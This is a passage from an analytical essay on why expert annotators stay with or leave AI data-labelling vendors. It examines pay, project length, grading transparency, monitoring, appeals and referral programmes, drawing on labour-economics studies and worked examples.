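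Short breaks can have the opposite effect. Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2015), inserted brief diversions such as comics into long runs of repetitive tasks on Mechanical Turk. The diversions kept people working longer without lowering the quality of their work. These workers were doing dull work for little money and could leave whenever they wanted, so boredom was a likely reason to stop. It may be a weaker reason for a physicist looking for a problem that an AI model can't solve. Katya, for example, enjoyed experimenting with the models.

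Some experts will prefer to keep doing what they do best rather than switch projects, particularly if each new project starts with tests. Ali Ansari, micro1's chief executive, told Fast Company Middle East that his company wants to predict how much an expert will enjoy a job, and that this is harder than predicting performance. Letting experts choose between two or three projects would be simpler, when a vendor has that many to offer.

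### Meaningful work

An expert might tolerate repetitive work if she thinks it matters. Chandler and Kapelner (2013), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this by hiring about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to do the same task, labelling medical images. The researchers told one group it was marking tumour cells to help medical research. They gave the other two groups no explanation, but told one of them that its labels would be discarded.

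People who heard about the tumour research were more likely to take part than those who heard nothing, and they labelled more images, with no clear change in quality. Those who expected their labels to be thrown away labelled about as many images as the group given no explanation, but less well. A vendor that measures only output could miss a similar drop in quality, because experts who think their work is pointless may keep submitting it at the usual speed while taking less care.

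Some experts have their own reasons for doing the work. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works with Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East that she hopes AI will take over record-keeping and give doctors more time to talk to patients. Mark Esposito, a Harvard professor who trained AI on policy questions for micro1 and later became its chief economist, sees "a bit of a social calling" in the work. Neither is a typical annotator, and both have other careers.

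For others, knowing the purpose makes the work harder to bear. A documentary maker told Mimi he felt he was "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave". Unlike Chandler and Kapelner's workers, who had no reason to object to cancer research, a screenwriter has good reason to object to a model that writes screenplays. A vendor that explains a project's purpose may gain some experts and lose others, but those who leave will do so before the vendor has trained them.

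### One long project or three short ones

Suppose an engineer has 12 weeks and can work 20 hours a week. She can take one long project at $70 an hour, or three short ones at $80. Each project begins with eight unpaid hours of tests and training. Each short project lasts three weeks and is followed by a week without paid work, in which she spends five hours on applications and waiting.

| Arrangement | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Earnings | Effective hourly pay |
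|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 12-week project at $70 | 240 | 8 | $16,800 | $67.74 |
| Three 3-week projects at $80, with gaps | 180 | 39 | $14,400 | $65.75 |
| The same three projects, with paid training | 204 | 15 | $16,320 | $74.52 |
| Three 4-week projects at $80, without gaps | 240 | 24 | $19,200 | $72.73 |

The short projects' advertised rate is 14% higher, but she earns 14% less in total and her effective hourly pay is slightly lower. The short projects would have to pay $82.42 an hour to match the long project's effective rate and $93.33 to match its total earnings. Most of her lost income comes from the gaps between projects. Without them, the short projects would be the better choice even with unpaid training.

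An engineer with a full-time job might still prefer the short projects with gaps. She doesn't depend on the money, she might enjoy the variety, and she could use the free weeks for something else. An unemployed engineer might need the missing $2,400 to pay a month's rent.

Switching projects also costs the vendor money. In the earlier example, a new expert lost the equivalent of ten hours' output during her first 40 paid hours. If that happens on every project, the vendor gets the equivalent of 230 full-speed hours from the long project, at about $73 each, and 150 from the three short projects with gaps between them, at about $96 each. The loss would be smaller if the second and third projects resembled the first, but she would then have less variety.

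The example also assumes that the long project runs for the full 12 weeks. Katya's first project ended within days, and Musen closed earlier than its managers had told people it would. If the long project has a one-in-three chance of ending after four weeks, with nothing to replace it, the engineer's expected pay from it is $13,067. That is less than the three short projects with gaps would pay if they all ran to plan.

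### Whether variety keeps expert annotators

Nobody seems to have measured how variety of projects affects the retention of expert annotators. Vendors could look for an effect in their own records, but annotators who stay longer have time for more projects, so those with more projects would tend to have stayed longer even if variety had no effect. For example, if a vendor offers everyone a new project every two months, someone who stays for a year may work on six, while someone who leaves after a month can work on at most one.

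A better comparison would take the experts still active after three months, count the projects each had worked on, and check who was still there six months later. Even this would make variety look better than it is if vendors offer the most projects to the people they like best. A vendor with enough work could settle the question by choosing at random who continues with similar tasks and who moves to something new. Both groups would need the same pay, hours and paid training, since differences in these could also affect who stays.

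## What experts are told about pay, clients and grading

An engineer choosing between one long project and three short ones needs to know how long each will last, what she will earn and how reviewers will judge her work. She also has reason to ask who the client is, what could get her removed from a project and what share of the client's payment she receives. Vendors usually tell her an hourly rate in advance but much less about the rest, sometimes because they don't know it themselves.

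### The rate and the length of a project

Mercor tells experts the hourly rate in its offer. At other vendors, the advertised rate may cover only part of the work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, a research engineer at an AI company, describes how a friend called R joined Outlier while studying mathematics and philosophy. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but about half of R's tasks turned out to be reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. Outlier also paid nothing for a question that the AI model answered too easily, and R could spend an hour looking for a harder one.

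If R had worked 20 hours, half writing and half reviewing, and lost two writing hours in this way, he would have earned $32.50 an hour. That may have suited R, who found that Outlier paid better than tutoring, but someone who had turned down other work to earn $50 an hour would have good reason to leave.

Vendors often can't say how long a project will last, because the client hasn't decided. An expert can still work out the least she needs to know. If she wants at least m dollars an hour for all her time, and the project pays w after U unpaid hours of tests and training, she needs this many paid hours:

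P = mU / (w − m)

If an engineer earns $80 an hour but also works eight unpaid hours, she needs at least 24 paid hours to average $60 an hour over all her time. A vendor that can't give her an end date may well know whether its client has ordered that much work for each person. If it doesn't tell her, she will probably keep applying elsewhere from her first day, and may leave for the first firm offer. But an overconfident answer can do more harm than no answer, as happened when Mercor closed its Musen project earlier than its managers had promised.

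### Clients, purposes and confidentiality agreements

R's projects were called Green Eggs and Ham, Cabbage Patch and Green Wizard, and Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a rival who learns that they ordered chemistry questions can infer that their model is weak at chemistry. Questions meant for testing also lose their value if they leak into training data. Vendors may also want secrecy because a client and an expert who know each other's names could deal with each other directly.

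Mercor's experts can lose their work for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and R could not list his work on his résumé. Such rules may keep some annotators where they are, because their experience is hard to show to another employer. They could also lead others to leave, because they make the work less valuable to, for example, a young mathematician who wants it to help their career. circe suggests skill certificates that annotators could take from one platform to another, and some account of what their data was used for.

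Some developers are less secretive. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published more than 40,000 comparisons of AI answers that the chip company NVIDIA had collected. They named the two vendors, Scale AI and the translation company Translated, reported that over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions took part, and printed the annotators' guidelines. OpenAI named its GDPval experts' former employers, and circe points out that Google DeepMind's technical report on its medal-winning mathematics model credits the data and evaluation experts who helped train it.

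A company training an unreleased model has more to lose from disclosure than the developers in these finished projects, and NVIDIA meant to give its dataset away. But the company's reasons for secrecy weaken with time, so an agreement could allow experts to name the client and their field of work a year after the project ends. The company can also share the purpose of the work more easily than its name. A lawyer who writes questions about leases all day already knows that somebody wants a model to handle leases, and confirming this would reveal very little. Experts who would object to the client or the use may leave anyway when they find out later.

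### How reviewers grade

Experts normally receive written instructions, and often a rubric, but these may leave out how strictly reviewers apply them. NVIDIA's annotators compared two answers on a scale that ran from "slightly better" to "much better". Those working through Scale AI tended to express clear preferences, while those working through Translated stayed closer to the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI had trained its annotators, openly or otherwise, to give stronger judgements. The two groups also rated different material, and Translated's questions may have been easier. If the researchers are right, an expert who moved between the two vendors could follow the same written scale and still have her new reviewers think her grades were wrong.

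Vendors have good reason to hide some parts of their checks. A test question stops working once annotators can recognise it. On the OpenAI projects that Cox reported on, reviewers aren't allowed to tell annotators what made them suspect AI use, presumably because someone who was cheating would then know what to change. Neither reason justifies withholding an explanation when a reviewer thinks a lawyer has misread a statute. If the lawyer learns only that her answer failed, she can't improve her next one or show that the reviewer was wrong, and she may decide that her grades have little to do with the quality of her work.

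R's problem with "too easy" questions was different, because he could not have learned from any guideline which questions the model would get right. Outlier could have shared that risk with him by paying a small amount for each honest attempt.

Clearer grading can also make people leave. In the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, most people who could see their accuracy scores quit once they fell below the required level. Without the scores, some would presumably have kept working and had their work rejected. The vendor's retention rate would have been higher, but those annotators would not have been paid.

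### Monitoring software

Mercor's monitoring program takes screenshots, which is understandable because a vendor that pays by the hour can't see the time it pays for. Without a check on padded hours, the vendor might switch everyone to payment per task, which would expose honest experts to rejections.

The software suits some work badly. A lawyer who reads a printed lease for ten minutes may look idle. If she uses the same computer for her practice, a screenshot could capture a client's document, which she has a professional duty to protect. A doctor with patient records open has the same problem. These experts might refuse the software, or leave once they realise what it records, unless the vendor explains exactly when it runs and who sees the screenshots.

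Monitoring also lets the vendor compare everyone's hours, while each expert sees only her own, so the vendor knows much more about how long tasks take. The retail expert whose target time fell by more than half couldn't tell whether her colleagues were meeting it. Saiph Savage's laboratory at Northeastern University has built browser extensions that let data workers share task times, according to circe. A vendor could publish the typical time, but its figure would be too low if people switch off the timer to meet their targets, as the retail expert did.

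### Removal and appeals

In its last message to R, Outlier told him that it had deactivated his account and was "unable to provide specific details regarding the nature of the violation". He could not appeal. He also had nobody to ask, because Outlier did not let annotators talk to each other on the platform and had always answered his messages within a minute, using what he took to be AI bots. This is one person's experience, told by a friend. Outlier may have had a sound reason to remove R, but neither he nor anyone he told could judge whether it did.

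Even careful vendors will remove some innocent people. Suppose 50 of a vendor's 1,000 experts secretly use AI. Reviewers catch 40 of them and wrongly suspect 4% of the other 950, which is 38 people. Almost half of the 78 people removed have done nothing wrong. If all 78 appeal and the vendor reinstates 30 of the innocent ones, it avoids $40,500 in replacement costs, at the earlier hypothetical figure of $1,350 each. Reviewing the appeals would cost $6,240 if each took an hour of a reviewer's time at $80. The vendor might also reinstate a few cheats, but the savings would cover the cost of several.

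That calculation leaves out the experts who see a colleague disappear from a project without explanation. They can't tell whether he cheated or whether the same could happen to them, so they have less reason to learn a project's rules thoroughly and more reason to keep an account open with another vendor. A vendor can protect its detection methods and still tell an expert which rule he allegedly broke, on which task, and how to respond.

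### The vendor's margin

Experts rarely learn what the client pays for their work. Vendors have reason not to tell them, because a rival could undercut the price and experts could ask for a larger share.

Prolific's chief operating officer, Jemma White, told Asplund that researchers who use the platform can see what participants earn and set the amount themselves, whereas managed vendors often operate as a "black box". White also warned that many companies in the field report everything clients pay as their own revenue, including the part that goes to annotators. White said the real test is what participants earn and what margin the company makes. White was promoting Prolific's way of doing business, but the warning is useful to anyone who tries to guess a vendor's margin from its revenue or, as annotators often do in their complaints, from its valuation.

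The margin matters most when pay falls. Suppose a vendor charges $120 an hour, pays experts $80 and then cuts their rate to $60. If the client still pays $120, the vendor's share has risen from $40 to $60. If the client now pays $90, the vendor's share has fallen to $30. Experts lose $20 an hour either way and can't tell which happened. Chen and Horton found that online workers are less likely to quit over a pay cut when they think the reason is fair, so a vendor whose share fell would gain by showing its figures. If a vendor doesn't show them, experts who understand this may suspect that it kept the difference.

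### micro1's commitments

In 2026, micro1 published "Human 1st", a set of commitments to its experts. Several address the gaps described above.

| Subject | micro1's commitment | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rate | Experts see it before they accept a project | Mercor states it in the offer; Outlier advertised only the higher of R's two rates |
| Scope | Clear written expectations before work starts | iMerit uses a signed statement of work; Mercor sends project instructions during onboarding |
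| Declining a project | No penalty and no effect on later opportunities | iMerit's annotators can lose a place by replying slowly |
| Appeals | A defined route for disputes over pay, status or a rejection | Mercor sets a deadline for disputing a pay deduction and its decision is final; R had no appeal at Outlier |

micro1 also says that its leaders are reachable on Slack and that project leads will be honest about changes. It does not undertake to name the client, estimate how long a project will last or disclose its margin. Its description of the appeals process gives no deadline, and leaves open who decides and whether an expert can keep working in the meantime.

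Experts can check some of these commitments, such as whether they saw the rate in advance. The right to decline is harder to verify, because an expert who turns down a project and hears nothing for two months can't know whether micro1 is punishing her or has no suitable work. The company could find out by comparing later offers made to experts who declined with those made to similarly qualified experts who accepted. It gives no such figures, nor does it say how many experts appeal or win, so the commitments are evidence only of what micro1 intends.

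An outside company runs a confidential hotline for micro1's experts. They can use it anonymously, in 113 languages, from their first offer. The link and access code are in a pinned post on the experts' Slack workspace, and the code changes from time to time. Experts who are removed and lose access to Slack could therefore lose the hotline when they most need it.

micro1's most unusual commitment concerns its "expert happiness index", which it tracks as a core metric and uses when it evaluates and rewards project leads. This gives a lead a personal reason to answer questions and announce pauses early. It also gives the lead a reason to get rid of unhappy people. Suppose the index were an average of experts' scores. On a project where 15 experts score 8 out of 10 and five score 4, it would be 7. If the five left, it would rise to 8 although nobody was any happier. micro1 could prevent this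 by surveying people after they leave or keeping their last scores in the average.

### What a good reputation is worth

Annotators who can't get reliable information from an employer may ask each other. Many workers on Mechanical Turk use Turkopticon, a volunteer-run site and browser add-on where they rate the people who post tasks. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) tested how much these ratings matter.

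Researchers set up 36 employer accounts on Mechanical Turk. Twelve received 8 to 12 good reviews each, twelve received as many bad ones, and twelve had none. The wording came from real reviews. Over three days the accounts took turns, an hour at a time, offering 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Accounts with good reviews received completed tasks about 50% faster than those with none and about twice as fast as those with bad reviews. Error rates hardly differed between the three groups.

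On the third afternoon, a worker noticed how alike the employers were and posted a list of them on Reddit. The researchers' preferred analysis leaves out the last 12 hours and adjusts for day and time. In that analysis, well-reviewed employers' lead shrinks to 84% over badly reviewed ones and about 35% over those without reviews, but the estimates are more certain.

Benson and colleagues calculated that an employer without reviews would have had to double its pay to recruit as fast as a well-reviewed one, and a badly reviewed employer would have had to almost triple it. The raises are this large partly because higher pay attracts relatively few extra workers on Mechanical Turk. If a 1% raise attracted 2% more experts to a vendor, it would need a 22% raise to match a rival that recruits 50% faster. That would still add about $18 to an $80 rate.

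The researchers also checked whether the ratings were accurate. One assistant picked tasks from employers with good, bad or no ratings, and a second did the tasks without knowing the employers' ratings. The employers promised about the same pay per task, but the well-rated ones paid 40% more per hour of work than the badly rated ones because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. The advertised pay didn't show this difference, and lists of expert vendors' hourly rates have the same weakness.

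During Turkopticon's crashes, workers moved from well-rated employers who had posted little work before to well-rated employers they already knew. Badly rated employers saw little change, probably because their workers had never looked at the ratings. A small vendor with fair terms therefore has the most to gain from public reviews. If it forbids its experts to discuss their projects, it loses some of the recruits their praise would bring.

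Benson and colleagues measured how fast workers arrived but not how long they stayed, though an expert who finds that a project matches its description has one less reason to quit in the first week.

### When people learn what colleagues earn

Information about colleagues' pay has different effects. California public employees' pay was legally public but hard to look up until the Sacramento Bee newspaper put it in an online database in 2008. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, e-mailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the database, then surveyed all employees a few days later. The e-mail raised the share who had used the database from about 20% to nearly 50%. Four fifths of the new users looked up people in their own department.

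Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied. The share who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Those above the median did not become more satisfied. An e-mail about a list of top administrators' salaries had no such effect, so the dissatisfaction probably came from comparison with close colleagues. An employee's pay rank in the department also mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

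Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey. Two to three years later, the researchers checked who was still in the campus directories. In the lowest-paid quarter, people who had received the e-mail were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Pay can also fall when everyone knows what everyone else earns. Suppose a vendor pays 20 tax lawyers $90 an hour each and makes $50 on every hour each of them works. One of them asks for $100. If nobody else will find out, the vendor is better off paying her the extra $10 than losing the $50. If the other 19 will hear of it and ask for the same, her raise costs $200 for each hour that they all work, and the vendor would rather let her go. Knowing this, she is less likely to ask, and the vendor can set one low rate for everybody.

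Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, develop this argument in a formal model and test it on laws that protect American employees who discuss their pay. In states that passed such laws, the share of private-sector employees whose employers forbade these discussions fell from 33% to 10%, and wages fell by about 2%. Wages fell by 3.2% among people with a four-year degree, who are more likely to negotiate their pay, and changed little among others. This fits the model, in which transparency lowers wages most where workers negotiate individually, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

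In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (2019), an earlier version of this work, Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen found similar effects in online markets for low-skilled temporary jobs, a setting closer to annotation. Wages were more equal but lower where workers could see each other's pay, and in a field experiment transparency raised employers' profits by 27%.

Most expert annotators can only accept or decline a posted rate, so they have little bargaining power to lose from pay transparency. A specialist approached individually by a recruiter might lose more. For a vendor, damage to morale is probably the greater danger, especially if it pays new recruits more than experienced experts for the same work. Equal pay for equal work, or a published rule that pays more for experience, would leave fewer unexplained pay differences for experts to discover. Secrecy also does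 harm that average wages don't measure, because people can't challenge unfair pay if they don't know about it.

Openness about what other employers pay has mostly helped workers. *Is Pay Transparency Good?* (Cullen, 2023) reviews studies in which job seekers who learned about pay across employers applied to better-paying ones and negotiated higher offers. Employers who learned what their competitors paid also had to compete harder. Stating a vendor's rate, unpaid hours and rejection rules in advance provides similar information, because an expert can use it to compare the project with her alternatives. She learns much less about those alternatives from a colleague's rate.

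Cullen also finds that employees can become more motivated when they learn what their seniors earn, because they see what a promotion would bring. At Outlier, R would have learned that checking other mathematicians' work paid half as much as his own work.

### Pay in research papers

Research papers could be another public source on annotators' pay. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at leading venues in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Those papers described 2,667 annotation tasks.

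| What the paper says about annotators' pay | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% of tasks | 36.7% |
| They worked unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| They were paid, with no amount | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| They were paid, with an amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |

Disclosure has clearly improved, but almost entirely because more papers mention pay at all. Among tasks described as paid, the share with a stated amount rose only from 64% to 66%. That amount may be per task or for the whole project, so readers can't always work out an hourly rate. Papers that used people to judge a model's output gave less detail about recruitment and pay than papers that built a dataset.

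In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist to help researchers reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no sign that it immediately and substantially improved overall reporting. Reporting had been improving since 2018, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

An AI model extracted these details from the papers. On a test set of 41 papers, it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as two human annotators matched each other. The researchers chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation, which may disclose more than other papers, so the true rates could be lower. Annotators may have been paid even if a paper doesn't mention pay.

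The share of tasks done by people with specialised knowledge rose from 19% to 37% between the two periods, so papers could become a useful record of what experts earn. For now, a lawyer who wants to know what rubric writing pays will learn more from job adverts, because vendors can sell data privately without it appearing in any paper.

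## Referrals and professional networks

A lawyer with a friend on a vendor's projects can ask the friend about things the adverts leave out, such as how often the work pauses and how strictly reviewers grade. Vendors pay for referrals, and Foody wrote in October 2025 that more than half of Mercor's new experts came through them.

That share is high. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that Americans find about half of their jobs through people they know, but that includes informal tips. Formal programmes supplied an average of 33% of hires at companies on a website focused on the American technology industry. Mercor may report more because it defines referrals loosely. Under its current rules, it pays almost anyone whose link a new expert used, including strangers who have never worked for it. Foody's figure also counts people when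 they join, so it isn't evidence that they stay.

### How the fees work

A referrer copies a personal link from the vendor's site and sends it to a friend or posts it online. The newcomer signs up through the link, goes through the usual screening and starts paid work. Mercor pays only the first person to refer someone, and pays nothing for people it has already hired. The newcomer generally has to claim the link within seven days of creating an account.

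micro1's *Refer your network to help build the future of AI* advertises up to $3,000 for each person hired. Other vendors tie the fee to the newcomer's pay or country:

| Vendor | Who may refer | Fee | Work the newcomer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Anyone except its full-time staff | 20% of the newcomer's earnings, up to four times the hourly rate | None before the fee starts; it normally ends after 20 paid hours |
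| Handshake | Contractors with an active account | 10% of the newcomer's hourly rate, for up to 40 hours | At least 10 paid hours within six months |
| micro1 | Anyone, including recruiters | A fixed amount for each role | 10 approved hours, though one line on its page gives 20 |
| Alignerr | People who have finished their own onboarding | Two payments, which vary by country | Onboarding for one payment, 10 hours of work for the other |

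Mercor and Handshake both pay at most $320 for the referral of an engineer who earns $80 an hour, however long she stays. If she leaves after five hours, Mercor pays $80 and Handshake pays nothing. If she leaves after 20 hours, Mercor pays the full $320 and Handshake pays $160. Handshake's fee reaches $320 only after 40 hours. Mercor's *Know great people?* gives an average rate of $106 an hour, which would make the maximum fee $424.

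These fees reward a referrer for finding someone who starts work, and only slightly for finding someone who stays. They may still be good value for the vendor. At $60 an hour, Mercor's fee is at most $240, less than the $300 cost of finding an expert in the earlier hypothetical example, and Mercor pays nothing for referred candidates it turns down.

Referrers can go unpaid even when the person they referred does the work. When Handshake changed its referral programme, some people had referred friends who had worked ten hours or more, but on projects that didn't qualify for a referral fee. Handshake treated those referrals as expired. Only active contractors can make referrals there, so the decision disappointed people the company presumably wanted to keep.

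### Why a referred expert might stay longer

Suppose a chemist refers a former colleague, and he stays much longer than the average newcomer. She may have warned him about pauses in the work, so he didn't quit when the first one came. If so, his advantage over other newcomers should be largest in the first weeks, because they soon learn the same things. A recruiter who has never done the work couldn't give him that advantage.

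Alternatively, she may have chosen him well. She knew he was patient and enjoyed inventing difficult problems, so he suited the work better than most applicants. That advantage should last as long as the work stays similar. If she noticed that he was reliable in general, he would also stay longer at vendors where she has never worked.

A referred annotator might instead stay because he likes working with the person who referred him. If so, he should be more likely to stay when they are on the same project, and more likely to leave when she does. Or he might stay because quitting would embarrass her. That concern should influence him most when she can see his record and the vendor judges her by it, and very little when nobody will tell her how he did.

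The referral fee could also delay a referred annotator's departure. If he works only until his friend is paid, departures from Handshake should cluster just after 40 hours.

### Referred workers in other industries

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills to other applicants but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, although referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. Friebel and colleagues report that referred workers in the eight call-centre and trucking firms were 10 to 11% less likely to leave. That figure excludes the one high-technology firm, which is the closest comparison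 with expert annotators.

A difference like this can arise even if being referred changes nobody's behaviour. For example, some experts might leave at 5% a month and others at 15%, wherever they work. If a vendor hires 50 people through referrals, 40 of them from the steadier group, and 50 through adverts, 20 of them from that group, the referred experts will leave at 7% a month and those hired through adverts at 11%. The referred experts are 36% less likely to leave, but only because of a selection effect. The vendor still benefits from hiring steadier people, but AI developers as a group gain nothing if those people would have stayed just as long with a rival vendor.

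Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, separated selection from the effect of being referred. They ran their experiment on oDesk, an online freelance marketplace, with workers in the Philippines who accepted $3 an hour or less. They hired experienced workers and asked them to recommend up to three others, without paying for referrals. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of others to apply, and hired everyone who applied within the wage limit. The referrers knew almost nothing about the coming tasks, so they couldn't prepare the people they recommended or choose people especially suited to the work.

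In one experiment, workers answered questions about a table of flights every other day for 12 days. The researchers told some referred workers that their referrers would never see their results, and 95% of this group applied to continue, compared with 73% of workers who had not been referred. For another group, they sent each referrer daily reports and implied that her promotion depended on her friend's performance. Many of these referrers apologised for late work and promised to encourage their friends, but the friends were no more likely to continue.

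Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered the same workers a five-day job under a different company name, without contacting the referrers. Among workers who took the job, 82% of those who had been referred applied to continue, compared with 62% of the others. This gap of 20 percentage points was close to the 23 points in the flight experiment, which suggests that most of the referred workers' persistence came from their own characteristics. Differences in their résumés did not explain the gap.

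Pairing workers with their referrers did help on a shared task. In a third experiment, pairs of workers had to agree on slogans for public health and safety campaigns. About a third of referred workers paired with somebody else's referrer submitted the same slogan as their partner, compared with more than twice that share of those paired with their own. Friends also enjoyed the task more. The researchers did not test whether friends stayed longer. Many expert annotators work alone, so a vendor would have to give friends a shared task to get this benefit.

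Workers referred by the least reliable fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no referral. Closer friends of the referrer tended to do better, although they looked weaker on paper. Both findings suggest that a vendor should consider who makes a referral instead of simply favoring every referred applicant.

oDesk jobs were short, and the workers had less reason to protect their standing with an employer than a radiologist has with hospital colleagues. Reputation may therefore matter more among experts who will meet again in their own profession. A vendor could find out by comparing people referred by colleagues with people referred by strangers. Mercor's help page includes the question of whether its own experts make better referrals than outsiders do. Its answer is only that it assesses every candidate individually.

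### How a programme affects people who never refer anyone

The largest benefit of a referral programme may come from employees who never refer anyone. Friebel and colleagues ran a 13-month experiment in all 238 stores of a European grocery chain where about 60% of store workers left each year. They randomly assigned the stores to five groups. One had no programme, one had a programme without a bonus, and the other three paid €50, €90 or €120 for a successful referral. The referrer received €15 when the new hire started, and the rest only if both of them stayed for five months. The largest bonus was about 40% of a cashier's monthly take-home pay.

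The programme produced only 85 referred hires. They were 45% less likely to leave each month than similar workers, and departures did not surge once the bonus was due. Larger bonuses brought more referrals but worse ones. Referred hires were 85% less likely to leave in the €50 stores, 40% in the €90 stores and 35% in the €120 stores, though each figure is based on a small number of people. Cashiers may be more willing to recommend a friend they are unsure about when the bonus is larger.

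Across all workers, stores with a referral programme had about 15% fewer departures than stores without one. There were far too few referred hires to explain this. Stores whose programme offered no bonus had roughly the same reduction, although nobody there made a referral. Workers hired before the experiment also became less likely to leave. When the company extended the programme to every store, the difference disappeared, as one would expect if the programme had caused it.

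The researchers asked 222 store managers and 113 cashiers for the most likely reason. Two thirds of the managers and half of the cashiers said that being involved in hiring made workers feel respected, or that workers liked having a say in who they worked with. The programme cut labour costs by up to 2.8%, and about 95% of the savings came from workers whom nobody had referred. A vendor that judged a similar programme by comparing referred experts with the others would miss nearly all of its value.

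Mercor and micro1 probably don't get this benefit. The grocery company asked its workers for advice and hired 97% of the people they recommended, compared with about 20% of other applicants. An expert may not feel especially trusted if professional recruiters get the same invitation and her friend has to take the same automated interview as everyone else. Handshake comes closer because it accepts referrals only from its own contractors. A vendor could go further by asking its best tax lawyers whom they would want on the next tax project, then telling them what it decided. The grocery experiment suggests that this might help even without a referral fee.

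### When referrals go wrong

Open programmes attract people who recruit for the money. Mercor lets referrers buy job slots on LinkedIn, provided the listing does not name Mercor or imply that they represent it. It allows 100 sign-ups through a referrer's link every 30 days. If a recruiter reaches that limit and Mercor hires five of the 100 at $80 an hour for 20 hours each, the recruiter earns $1,600. The recruiter has little reason to discourage anyone from applying, even though the 95 who are not hired would lose 95 unpaid hours between them if each spent an hour on an application and interview.

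A stranger who recruits through referral posts may know nothing about the projects, so the newcomer misses the main thing a friend could offer, which is knowledge of the work. Anonymous listings also make a vendor look less trustworthy. Katya thought Mercor was a scam when another company's LinkedIn post led her to it. Jobright, a job-search company, lists "constant referral posts" among the reasons people are sceptical of Mercor.

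Mercor partly remedies wrongly credited referrals by letting an expert dispute a referrer she doesn't recognise. The referrer then has five business days to show that the two had been in touch beforehand. If he can't, he gets no fee, but nobody else can refer her either, so a friend who actually recommended her also gets nothing.

Referrals can also bring people into projects that are about to end. A Mercor referrer can collect the whole fee within 20 paid hours, even if the project closes the next day. Under Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions*, referrers have no authority to promise how long the work will last, and most couldn't know. A friend who spent eight unpaid hours on tests and training may blame the person who recommended the work. Friebel and colleagues found that grocery workers who cared about their friends could be reluctant to recommend jobs that people saw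 as unattractive. Referrals made up three times as large a share of hires in the company's other jobs as in its grocery jobs. A fall in referrals from experienced experts might therefore show a vendor that they think less of its projects before they leave.

Newcomers may also compete with their referrers for work. Suppose 30 engineers share 600 hours of tasks at $80 an hour, and each gets 20 hours. If one of them refers a friend to the project, she loses about 40 minutes of work, or $52, but earns about $310 from Mercor's referral fee. If all 30 do the same, everyone gets ten hours. Each of the original engineers then loses $800 in pay and earns $160 in fees from the project, which leaves her $640 worse off, even though each had a financial reason to refer a friend.

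A pool built through referrals can also become too uniform. The grocery workers tended to refer people of similar backgrounds, and *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) lists nepotism and harm to under-represented minorities among the risks. Pallais and Sands simulated an employer that hired the more promising half of their applicants. When the employer could see both résumés and referrals, it hired 79% of the referred applicants and 9% of the others. Under this kind of selection, a good tax lawyer with no contacts in the business would have little chance of being hired.

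When referred experts have similar backgrounds, that can affect the data too. Lawyers from the same firm may miss the same things, and so may annotators who have worked together for months. A vendor could recruit part of each project's team outside its referral network. It could also give referred experts' work to reviewers who don't know them, since a Mercor reviewer might otherwise judge a friend's work while receiving a referral bonus worth a fifth of that friend's pay.

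### Forums and chat groups

Experts also exchange information without a vendor's help, as contractors on Mercor's Musen project did on Reddit when the project closed. Forum users can report late payments and projects with no tasks, as well as openings. Referral fees discourage such warnings, since people who want others to use their links have a reason to leave out bad news. Forums overrepresent bad news if people who have just lost work post more often than people who are busy.

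Confidentiality rules limit what experts can say about their work. Mercor's *On LinkedIn and Professional Networks* lets them describe a project in general terms, such as writing coding problems that AI models could not solve, but not share specifics or suggest that they worked for the client. An expert could probably tell a friend that her work had stopped for three weeks, but she might hesitate if she isn't sure what counts as confidential. Vendors could make referrals more useful by stating that experts may discuss pay, hours and pauses in work.

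Warning applicants about a project's drawbacks can improve retention because some people who would have left early never join. If ten of 50 applicants hear that a project has long gaps in work and decide not to join, the vendor starts with fewer experts but probably has fewer early departures. The people it trains are also more likely to use the training. The vendor may still prefer the larger group if it needs the data within a week.

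Chat groups can also lead experts to leave, because members hear about other vendors' projects. In the model of quitting described earlier, an engineer who gets an outside offer every two months, with one offer in five beating her current rate, has a 15% chance of leaving each month. If a chat group doubles the number of offers she hears about, her chance of leaving rises to 25%. If only one offer in 20 beat her current rate, doubling the offers would raise it from 7.5% to 10%.

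## Short-term bonuses compared with lasting improvements

A vendor whose engineers keep hearing about better offers can try to keep them with a short-term bonus, which is extra pay for a limited period or target on top of an unchanged regular rate. Or it can make a lasting improvement, such as a higher rate or earlier payment. A bonus usually costs less because it ends. But it may only delay the departure of an engineer who stays just for the bonus, since she can leave as soon as she has been paid.

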